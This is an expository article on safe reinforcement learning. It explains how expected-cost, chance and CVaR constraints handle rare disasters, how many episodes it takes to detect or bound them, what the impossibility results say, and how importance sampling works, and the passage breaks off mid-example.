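# Estimating rare catastrophic costs from finite samples in safe reinforcement learning

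## Cost constraints and what each one sees of a rare disaster

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each possible action in each state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to the end, and the return R is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

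An agent trained like this may earn its return by dangerous means, because the training procedure doesn't measure danger. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that takes danger into account. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among its promising uses, along with the fine-tuning of language models, where developers want helpful answers without harmful ones. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each dangerous act, but would then have to decide how large a penalty a collision deserves. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) describes that tuning as slow manual work that changes with every problem. The usual remedy is to measure danger as a separate cost and set a limit on it.

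### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent with two accounts is the constrained Markov decision process, for which most authors cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the present state and action alone fix those probabilities, whatever happened earlier. The constrained version adds a cost function, which puts a number of zero or more on each step, and a budget d. The episode cost is the total over the T steps of an episode,

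$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t ,$$

and in its most common form the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d .$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. For example, in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) train simulated robots on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of test tasks, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. In the running tasks, a step costs 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise, so the budget allows 25 speeding steps per episode on average.

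Many papers discount the sum, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) discount in one of their two problems but not in the other, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. Discounting can greatly reduce the weight of a late disaster. With γ = 0.99, the value Tetteh and Fleming use in training, a cost of 1,000,000 at step 1,000 adds only about 43 to the sum. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate their finished policies on the undiscounted total, and C means the undiscounted total here too.

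### Three limits on a random cost

The same policy produces different costs in different episodes because the starting state, the environment and often the policy itself involve chance. The episode cost is therefore a random variable. *TRC* (2023) notes that a safety constraint can be based on either its probabilities or its expectations. Three kinds of constraint matter for rare disasters.

The **expected-cost constraint** is the formula above, 𝔼[C] ≤ d. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents it as the standard form, which designers concerned with rare events may replace. Much of its appeal is convenience. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, so any method that estimates future reward can also estimate future cost. Wachi and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of reward and cost then behaves like a single reward, which many training algorithms exploit. Lu and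 Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that if the transition probabilities are known, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

The mean cost does not show how cost is spread over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming imagine a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Chen and colleagues object more strongly that an expected-cost constraint can allow a violation in every episode as long as the total stays under the threshold, while in driving even one collision is unacceptable.

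The **chance constraint** limits how often an episode goes over:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta ,$$

where δ is the share of episodes that the designer is prepared to see fail. A close variant names a set of unsafe states and limits the probability that the agent enters any of them during an episode. The variant has a neat link to the expected-cost constraint. Let every step in an unsafe state cost 1. The probability of at least one such step can never exceed the expected number of such steps, so a policy with expected cost of at most δ also enters the unsafe set in at most a share δ of episodes. The reverse does not hold, since one bad episode may contain hundreds of unsafe steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade between reward and safety. It is also harder work. As Lu and Yi explain, the probability depends on the whole course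 of the episode, and the set of policies that meet the constraint is generally nonconvex, which makes searching it difficult.

**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. For a share α,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share u of episodes stay at or below. In words: rank all episodes by cost, take the most costly share α, and average them. The constraint is CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. In the example with ten bad episodes in a hundred, the worst tenth consists of exactly those ten, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 while the mean is 10. At α = 1 the worst share is everything and CVaR becomes the ordinary average, as *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) observes. As α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst cost possible.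 Few designers want to go that far: a car whose goal is never to crash, in the example of Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, would never leave the garage.

A second formula for the same quantity underlies most algorithms that train on CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\ \Big\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big] \Big\} .$$

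This formula replaces the ranking of episodes with an ordinary average of the amounts by which costs exceed a threshold ν. The minimum is reached when ν equals the value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that no more than a share α of episodes exceed. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so a policy that satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d also satisfies the chance constraint with δ = α. It satisfies the expected-cost constraint as well.

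Here α is always the worst share of outcomes, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10 per cent. Other papers use two opposite conventions, sometimes within the same paper. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who were managing financial portfolios, set a confidence level of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 and averaged the losses beyond it, so 0.90 refers to the worst tenth. Chow and colleagues use the confidence level in their formula but describe the result as the average of the worst α-fraction. Majumdar and Pavone do the reverse, averaging the worst share α in their formula but describing it as the upper (1−α)-tail. *Return Capping* (2025) also uses α for the worst share, but of returns, so the worst outcomes are the lowest values. If α = 0.1 is read as a confidence level, it refers to the worst nine-tenths of episodes, and averaging those gives something close to a plain average.

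### A robot that fails once in 100,000 episodes

Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 10. An ordinary episode costs 5, but one episode in 100,000 ends in a disaster that costs 1,000,000. The designer knows all of this exactly, so nothing has to be estimated.

The expected cost is

$$0.99999 \times 5 \;+\; 0.00001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \;\approx\; 5 + 10 \;=\; 15 ,$$

half as much again as the budget allows. Two-thirds of it comes from the disaster.

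For CVaR at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes contains all the disasters (a share of 0.00001) and fills up with ordinary episodes (a share of 0.09999):

$$\frac{0.00001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.09999 \times 5}{0.1} \;\approx\; 105 .$$

The robot exceeds the budget tenfold. The second formula gives the same answer with ν = 5. The disaster exceeds that threshold by 999,995, or about 10 per episode on average. Dividing by 0.1 gives 100, and adding back the 5 gives 105. The ordinary cost stays at 5 as α shrinks, while the disaster's contribution of 10 is multiplied by 1/α, so at α = 0.01 the robot's CVaR is about 1,005.

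A chance constraint with δ = 1 per cent allows at most one episode in a hundred to cost more than 10. The robot exceeds that cost in a share of only 0.00001 of episodes, a thousandth of what the constraint permits, so it passes. It would still pass if the disaster cost a billion, which would raise the expected cost to about 10,005 and the CVaR to about 100,005, because the constraint limits how often the cost exceeds 10, not by how much.

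Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which VaR misleads a robot choosing between two controllers. One costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. VaR at a level of 0.3, the lowest threshold that meets a chance constraint at that level, is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the one with a 20 per cent chance of costing ten billion. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. Bank regulators used to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses mainly by VaR. After the heavy losses of 2008 they moved to expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) attributes the change to VaR's shortcomings in capturing extreme losses.

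The chance constraint can still be a good tool. Majumdar and Pavone think it suits yes-or-no events such as a collision, where the designer cares only whether the event happened. The robot also passes partly because δ is so large. With δ at one in a million it would fail, since its disasters are ten times as frequent. Lu and Yi call the chance constraint the stronger safety requirement of the two, and they are right about the policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten, which meets an expected-cost budget of 25 but fails any chance constraint with δ below 10 per cent. The robot, however, meets the chance constraint and exceeds the expected-cost budget. Neither constraint therefore implies the other, and only the expected-cost constraint accounts for a disaster whose probability is far below δ.

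However, both the expected-cost and CVaR constraints depend on the cost that the designer assigns to the disaster. The robot breaks the expected-cost budget only if the disaster costs more than about 500,000, and the CVaR budget at α = 0.1 only if it costs more than about 50,000. This matters in practice because costs are often simple flags. Wachi and colleagues assume a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. Such a limit is harmless if the designer rescales the budget and the ordinary costs along with the disaster. But in the speed-limit tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, a step costs 1 or nothing and an episode has at most 1,000 steps, so no episode can cost more than 1,000. If the cost of the robot's disaster were capped at 1,000, the robot's expected cost would drop to 5.01 and its CVaR to 5.1, and it would meet both budgets.

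### Missing by definition and missing by sampling

A constraint can miss a disaster in two ways. First, a policy can satisfy the constraint even when the designer knows the exact distribution of costs, as the robot satisfies the chance constraint at 1 per cent. More data cannot help in this case, so the designer has to change the measure, the tolerance δ or the cost assigned to the disaster. Second, the true value can break the limit while the estimate does not, because the sampled episodes happen not to include the disaster. The expected-cost and CVaR constraints are vulnerable to this second failure. They correctly reject the robot's policy only if the designer already knows that the disaster occurs in one episode in 100,000.

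People training or testing a real policy don't have that knowledge. They run the policy for N episodes, record the costs C₁, …, C_N, and estimate 𝔼[C] by the average of the N costs, the probability by the fraction above d, and CVaR by the average of the αN largest. To measure the tail, Tetteh and Fleming run each finished policy for 100 episodes and average the ten most costly. Training also relies on samples. The algorithm in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) sorts a batch of sampled outcomes and adjusts the policy using only the worst fraction α.

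For the robot, a test of 100 episodes will almost always consist of 100 ordinary ones, each costing 5.

| Constraint on the robot | True value | Estimate from 100 ordinary episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 10 | about 15: fails | 5: passes |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 10 | about 105: fails | 5: passes |
| Probability of a cost above 10 at most 1% | 0.001%: passes | 0%: passes |

The estimates all look alike, and only the chance constraint gives the correct result. A hundred episodes is plainly too few, and the number needed depends on the disaster probability. The same test is adequate for the policy that fails one time in ten, since about ten of its hundred episodes will be bad and both the mean and the CVaR will be roughly right.

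Switching from the mean to CVaR therefore does not make up for a disaster missing from the sample, although people choose CVaR when they worry about the tail. At α = 0.1, CVaR gives a disaster ten times the weight that the mean does. But if every sampled episode is ordinary, the worst 10% are ordinary too, so there is no disaster to receive the extra weight.

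## How many episodes it takes for a disaster to appear

Suppose the designer runs the robot for 10,000 episodes instead of 100. Each episode is ordinary with probability 0.99999, so the probability that all 10,000 are ordinary is 0.99999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 0.905. In about nine tests out of ten, then, the designer records only costs of 5 and estimates the expected cost at 5. Nearly all the other tests contain exactly one disaster, which raises the estimate to about 105. About one test in 220 contains two disasters, which raises it to about 205.

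No test of this length can give the true value, 15, because the possible estimates start at 5 and go up in steps of 100. Plain sampling is still unbiased, so the average estimate over a great many independent tests would be very close to 15. But a designer who runs only one test gets either 5 or at least 105, which is seven times the true value.

The usual error bar is misleading when a test contains no disasters. It is based on the standard error, estimated as the standard deviation of the recorded costs divided by √n. If every recorded cost is 5, the standard deviation is zero and the estimate is 5 ± 0. The real standard error of a 10,000-episode test is about 32, twice the true mean. A nominal 95 per cent interval calculated this way contains the true mean only if at least one disaster occurs, which happens in fewer than one test in ten.

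### The chance of a clean test

The same calculation works for any disaster probability p. If the n episodes are independent and the policy stays fixed, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no disaster in } n \text{ episodes}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np} .$$

The chance of a clean test, meaning one with no disasters, depends only on np, the average number of disasters in a test of that length. It is 37 per cent at np = 1 and 5 per cent at np = 3, so the designer needs about 3/p episodes, or 300,000 for the robot, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same limit to argue against random testing, but it wrongly puts the chance of a clean test after 2/p episodes at over 50 per cent. The correct figure is e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent.

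Meeting the disaster once does not settle whether the robot is within its budget of 10, as the following figures for the robot show.

| Episodes in the test | Chance of no disaster | Chance that the estimate is within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 7% |

In a test of 300,000 episodes, one disaster adds only 3.3 to the average cost, so the estimate is 8.3 and the robot passes. In a test of a million episodes, the designer should see ten disasters on average, but one test in fifteen has five or fewer, and the robot passes those tests too.

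### What a clean test rules out

The formula also works in the other direction. Suppose a test of n episodes contains no disaster. The designer can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would have been a surprise. Taking 5 per cent as the mark of a surprise and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After n episodes without a disaster, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on the disaster probability at 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 such episodes the bound is 0.0003, thirty times the robot's real disaster probability. Tetteh and Fleming's tests ran for 100 episodes, which gives a bound of about 3 per cent if no disaster occurs. If one does, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

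An upper bound is less than a measurement. To measure p, the designer divides the number of disasters by n, and the standard error of that fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the robot at 10,000 episodes this is about 0.00003, which looks tiny. But the designer is going to multiply it by a cost of 1,000,000, so what counts is its size compared with p. That is the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

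A relative standard error of 10 per cent requires n = 100/p episodes, or ten million for the robot. The estimate will still be off by more than 10 per cent about one time in three. Getting within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 384/p episodes under the normal approximation. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) put the figure at roughly 480/p in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, and an inequality they prove without the approximation gives about 1,100/p. All these figures are proportional to 1/p, so a disaster ten times rarer takes ten times as many episodes to measure with the same relative accuracy.

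### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured how often agents they had trained failed catastrophically. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to stand without falling. Each episode starts from a standing pose and lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the humanoid fails catastrophically if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Training took just under 300,000 episodes. They then ran each of five trained agents for five million episodes to measure how often it fell. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, the worst once in 60,000 and the best once in 180,000.

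A tester who ran the median agent for 300,000 episodes, more than its whole training had used, would still have had a 6.5 per cent chance of seeing no fall. With 10,000 episodes, that chance would have been about 90 per cent. Even in simulation, finding a single fall by plain sampling took 77 hours on average. Uesato and colleagues needed thousands of times fewer episodes to find a fall when they picked starting poses that were likely to end in one.

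Measuring the rate of falls took more episodes than finding one fall. Plain sampling needed 510,000 episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three at 95 per cent confidence. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, that is fewer than five falls on average. To establish the true value, Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million episodes, and they report that two standard errors came within 20 per cent of it. This is consistent with the formula 1/√(np) for the relative standard error, which gives about 15 per cent when doubled.

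Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies from different points in training. When the plain-sampling evaluation ended, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so an experimenter could only have chosen among those 36 at random. To measure how often each policy fell, they ran another 160,000 episodes per policy, eight million in all, which took 231 days of processor time. Two policies had still not fallen. They assigned those two a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 and called this conservative, but by the rule of three, no falls in 160,000 episodes is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 53,000.

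Reliability did not improve steadily over training either, and some later policies fell more often than earlier ones. A record without failures therefore applies only to the policy tested, and the count must restart after any further training. This is a problem for safe reinforcement learning, where the policy changes with every update and the algorithm estimates its cost from a fresh batch of episodes each time.

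### Checking a budget with a known maximum cost

To check an expected-cost constraint the designer doesn't have to measure p. An upper bound on the average cost is enough, provided the designer knows the largest cost M that an episode can have. Fix a threshold t before the test. Episodes that cost t or less contribute at most t to the average, and the others contribute at most M times their probability. If none of the n episodes exceeds t, the rule of three limits that probability to 3/n, so at 95 per cent confidence

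$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le t + \frac{3M}{n} .$$

For the robot, t is 5 and M is 1,000,000. After 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is 305, about thirty times the budget of 10. To meet the budget, the designer needs the disaster contribution, 3M/n, to be at most 5, which takes 600,000 clean episodes.

This test almost always rejects the robot, which would complete 600,000 episodes without a disaster only about once in 400 attempts. But it also often rejects good policies. A better robot that has a disaster once in a million episodes has an expected cost of 6, well within budget, but only a 55 per cent chance of passing. If the designer decides beforehand to tolerate one disaster, the better robot is more likely to pass, but the test needs about 950,000 episodes.

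By the same reasoning, certifying the CVaR constraint at α = 0.1 takes six million clean episodes, because CVaR multiplies the disaster's contribution by ten. Certifying the chance constraint at δ = 1 per cent takes only about 300, and the designer doesn't have to know M.

A general-purpose inequality gives a much larger number. Hoeffding's inequality, which Uesato and colleagues discuss, gives the number of samples needed to keep an average within a chosen distance of the true mean when every value lies between 0 and M. That number grows with the square of M. For the robot, an error of at most 5 at 95 per cent confidence would take about 60 billion episodes. The inequality has to hold even for the most variable costs possible within the range, such as those of a robot that has a disaster in half its episodes, whereas the 600,000 figure relies on the test having had no disasters.

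### Why no one can do without the cap

A designer who doesn't know M can't use the bound 3M/n, and can't learn M from a clean test, where the largest cost is 5. More sophisticated statistics do not solve this problem. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no procedure gives a useful confidence bound on a mean from a finite sample without some restriction on the possible distributions.

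The argument uses the probability that a sample contains no disaster. Suppose a procedure turns any 10,000 episode costs into an upper limit U, and guarantees that U is at least as large as the true mean in at least 95 per cent of tests, whatever the distribution of costs. Suppose also that it returns U = 20 for a machine that always costs 5. A second machine behaves the same way, except that one episode in a million costs 100 million, so its mean is about 105. In 99 per cent of tests, the second machine produces 10,000 costs of 5, the same data as the first, and the procedure again returns 20. The limit is therefore below the true mean in at least 99 per cent of tests, which contradicts the guarantee that this happens in at most 5 per cent.

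Raising U doesn't help, because for any finite limit there is a second machine with a mean above it whose costly episodes are so rare that they almost never appear in the test. If the procedure returns 1,000 for the harmless machine, for example, the second machine's rare cost can be 10 billion. A valid procedure must therefore return infinity for the harmless machine in at least 95 per cent of tests.

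*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) states the theorem for a family of distributions in which each has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. The last condition allows the second machine, which is a mixture of the harmless one and a very costly one. Chen's notes cover the version for quantities that are never negative, which applies to costs. The theorem also rules out a valid finite upper limit on CVaR. CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so any such limit would also be a valid upper limit on the mean.

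Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, respond to the theorem by assuming a known, bounded range. They contrast intervals that are valid for every distribution on that range and every sample size with intervals from bell-curve approximations and the bootstrap. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the recorded ones, so if all 10,000 recorded values are five, every new sample contains only fives and the estimated uncertainty is zero. The other common approach is to assume a particular shape for the tail beyond the data, as extreme value theory does, but this has its own sample requirements.

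Simulated benchmarks usually cap the cost of an episode, because the task's designer sets the largest cost per step and the longest episode. Under the cap of 1,000 in Tetteh and Fleming's speed-limit tasks, 600 clean episodes would bound the contribution of the robot's disaster at 5. But the designer would have certified the robot with its disaster counted at a thousandth of the real cost. The bound is only as good as the designer's reasons for believing that no episode can cost more than the cap.

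### When 5 per cent is larger than the risk

All the bounds so far hold at 95 per cent confidence, the customary level in most of science, so the procedure gives a false bound in up to 5 per cent of tests. That error rate is usually tolerable when measuring a length or a success rate. Here the disaster probability is 0.00001, so the chance of a false bound can be 5,000 times the probability being estimated.

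Ahn and colleagues work out what this does to a cautious assessment. Suppose that an estimate is within a relative width r of the true p, except with probability β, and that the assessor assumes the worst, p = 1, whenever the estimate is wrong. The assessor's figure for the disaster probability is then

$$\beta + (1-\beta)(1+r)\,p .$$

With β = 0.05, r = 0.1 and the robot's p, this comes to 0.05001, almost all of which is β. Running another ten million episodes to narrow the estimate would barely change the figure.

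Ahn and colleagues recommend setting β at or below the size of p itself. Doing so requires only moderately more episodes, because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/β. In the zero-failure test, the 3 in the rule of three is ln(1/0.05), rounded. At β = 0.00001 it becomes ln(100,000), about 11.5, so the test needs a little under four times as many episodes. This β is still too large for the robot, because a 0.00001 chance of a cost of 1,000,000 uses up the whole budget of 10. With β at one in a million, the chance of a false bound accounts for 1 of the 5 units available to the disaster, so the clean episodes must show that the disaster's expected cost is at most 4. That takes about 3.5 million clean episodes, against 600,000 at the customary β of 0.05.

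Assuming p = 1 whenever the bound fails is very pessimistic, because it means that a robot with 600,000 clean episodes would have a disaster every time. A designer with independent grounds for ruling out high disaster probabilities, such as an engineering analysis, can reasonably assume a lower value. But the assurance then depends partly on those grounds, so the designer should state them alongside the 95 per cent figure.

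### The price of learning under CVaR

The calculations above concern one fixed policy, but a learning algorithm has to compare many. Theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of samples such an algorithm needs when the objective is CVaR, meaning that every algorithm needs at least that many on some problem. Most of this work uses return, where low is bad, and writes τ for the worst share of outcomes, which is α here.

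Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study an agent that learns over repeated episodes in problems with S states and A actions. They scale each episode's total return to lie between 0 and 1 and apply CVaR to that total. Regret is the gap in CVaR between the best policy and the one the algorithm used, summed over K episodes. For α below one half, they prove that regret on the hardest problems is at least on the order of √(SAK/α). Reducing the average gap to ε on these problems therefore takes at least on the order of SA/(αε²) episodes.

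The proof uses two actions that are hard to tell apart. The first gives a return of 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise. The worst α share of its returns is all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. The second fails slightly less often, with probability α − η, so its worst α share includes some ones and its CVaR is η/α. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of α/η² episodes, or 1/(αg²), where g = η/α is the difference in CVaR. For a gap of 0.1 at α = 0.1, the failure rates are 10 and 9 per cent, and distinguishing them takes about a thousand episodes. For the same gap at α = 0.001, the rates are 0.1 and 0.09 per cent, and it takes about a hundred thousand.

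Because ε is measured as a fraction of the whole range of returns, a small ε can raise the number of episodes far more than the factor of ten at α = 0.1. If the robot's costs are scaled so that the disaster counts as 1, its CVaR of 105 becomes 0.000105 and the budget becomes 0.00001. An algorithm that comes within ε = 0.01 of the best CVaR could then be off by 10,000 in the original costs, so it could ignore the disaster and still meet that target. For a disaster much rarer than α, most of the difficulty comes from needing a small ε, which the formula squares.

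Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at every step instead of once to the total. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that this is more cautious, because CVaR of the total may let the agent pass through catastrophic states as long as the overall risk stays acceptable. They consider endless episodes with discounted rewards and assume a generative model, a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. They prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed that grows as 1/α for small α, and give an algorithm that needs a number of samples growing as 1/α².

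*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, preprint, May 2026) claims to close this gap with a lower bound that grows as 1/α² for the same kind of problem. This would mean that the algorithm of Deng and colleagues already has the best possible dependence on α. There is reason to be cautious, because the paper's general theorem contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability of moving to a good state and 1 − q that of moving to a bad one. If 1 − q is larger than α, the worst α share of outcomes contains only bad ones, and small changes in q don't affect CVaR. So 1 − q can hardly exceed α, and the factor is then at most about α, which cancels one of the two powers of 1/α. On this reading, the construction gives a bound of 1/α, as in the earlier work, and whether the number of samples must grow as 1/α²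 is still open.

Mortensen and Talebi also have a better-supported result that applies directly to disasters. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the worst possible outcome, and they show that no finite number of samples is enough to learn that in general. For example, an agent might always reach a good state in one problem but reach a bad state once in a billion tries in another. The worst outcomes differ by a fixed amount however rare the bad state is, but by the zero-hit argument the algorithm would need around a billion samples to tell the two problems apart, and more if the bad state were rarer. Deng and colleagues show that if every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, the number of samples needed is of the order of SA/p_min, which again grows in proportion to one over the probability of the rarest event.

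### The curse of rarity in driving

The robot and the humanoid can run for millions of episodes in simulation, but testing a car on the road is expensive. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would do better not to deploy a car that has at-fault accidents more often than that, and it would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to find out whether the car does. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below this threshold would take 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

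Human drivers average about 100 million miles per fatality, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Some commentators want automated cars to be up to 100 times safer, which would mean about one fatality in ten billion miles. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles without a fatality. Liu and Feng also cite California's reports for 2021, in which disengagements, where the automated driving system hands over or a human takes control, occurred about once in 50,000 miles. Engineers can collect such events, but they are about 2,000 times as common as fatalities at the human rate.

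Liu and Feng modelled the term "curse of rarity" on Richard Bellman's "curse of dimensionality", which describes how data become sparse as the number of variables grows. Both problems affect driving, because roads, weather and other drivers combine in countless ways, and hardly any recorded miles contain information about the dangerous combinations.

Liu and Feng argue that rarity also hinders training. A neural network learns by estimating a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its parameters would improve the objective, from a batch of samples. Suppose that only a share ρ of the samples are safety-critical and that the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the gradient estimate from all the data is then at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that keeps only the critical samples' contributions.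 If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The proof assumes that the size of a sample's contribution doesn't depend on whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng think this is plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The assumption is harder to defend later, so the exact factor of 1/ρ matters less than the finding that rarity increases the variance.

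Using only the critical data would be the natural solution, but it requires deciding which data are critical. According to Liu and Feng, the critical data should include both crashes and near misses, because the network has to learn from successes as well as failures. Even in an episode that ends in a crash, long stretches of driving may have had nothing to do with the crash.

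## Importance sampling: making the disaster common and correcting for it

In a simulator, the designer can set the conditions so that disasters happen far more often than they naturally would, run the agent, and correct for the change by counting each disaster as a small fraction of one. This is importance sampling, and for the robot it cuts the number of episodes needed a thousandfold. It can also give a badly wrong estimate, usually with results that look excellent.

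### The estimator

Let x stand for everything random about an episode: the starting state, the weather, the behaviour of other drivers, any chance in the policy. Let f(x) be the natural probability of x. The disaster probability p is the sum of f(x) over the set D of episodes that end in disaster. Now choose any other distribution g, the proposal distribution, and multiply and divide by it:

$$p = \sum_{x \in D} f(x) = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\, g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,w(x)\,\mathbf{1}_D(x)\,\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} .$$

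Here w(x) is the importance weight, and 1_D(x) is 1 if the episode ends in disaster and 0 otherwise. (For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum.) The last expression is an average under the proposal, so the designer can draw n episodes from g and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}_D(x_i) .$$

If the proposal gives positive probability to every naturally possible way of failing, each term has mean p and the estimator is unbiased. If the proposal never produces some way of failing that has natural probability m, the estimator's mean is p − m, however many episodes the designer runs. Replacing 1_D with the episode cost C gives an estimator of the expected cost, for which the proposal must give positive probability to every naturally possible episode with a cost above zero.

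Suppose a gust of wind causes the robot's disaster and the simulator lets the designer set how often gusts blow. The designer raises the rate from 1 in 100,000 episodes to 1 in 100. Each disaster then has a weight of 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001, and each ordinary episode has a weight of about 1.01. A run of 10,000 episodes contains about 100 disasters, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.001/10,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true probability. The number of disasters varies from run to run by about √100 = 10, so the standard error is about 10 per cent of p. Plain sampling needs about ten million episodes to reach the same standard error.

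The same run also estimates the expected cost. Each disaster contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 and each ordinary episode about 5.05, so the average is 15, with a standard error of about 1. Fewer than one such run in a million would estimate that the robot is within its budget, compared with nine in ten runs with plain sampling.

### The ideal proposal

A rate of 1 in 100 is a reasonable guess, but there is a best choice. The variance of the estimator is

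$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{x \in D}\frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)} - p^2\Big) ,$$

and it falls to zero if the proposal is

$$g^{*}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{p}\ \text{ for } x \in D, \qquad g^{*}(x) = 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The ideal sampling distribution is the natural distribution restricted to the episodes that end in disaster. Every episode drawn from it has weight exactly p, the probability of disaster under the natural distribution, so a single episode is enough to estimate p without error.

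O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p. The designer would also have to know which episodes end in disaster before running them. Running plain episodes and keeping only the disasters does produce draws from g*, but each draw takes 100,000 episodes on average, and the weights are still unknown.

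For the expected cost, the ideal proposal makes each episode likely in proportion to f(x)C(x). For the robot, this means a disaster in two-thirds of episodes, which is the disaster's share of the expected cost. Each disaster then has a weight of 0.000015 and each ordinary episode a weight of 3, so every episode has a weighted cost of 15. The designer would have to know the expected cost already to choose two-thirds, but a disaster rate of 1 in 100 gives most of the practical benefit.

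### A second route to the disaster

Now suppose that a sensor fault also causes the disaster and occurs naturally as often as the gust, once in 100,000 episodes. The true disaster probability is then 0.00002. The designer doesn't know about the fault and uses a proposal that produces gusts once in 100 episodes but the fault only once in a billion.

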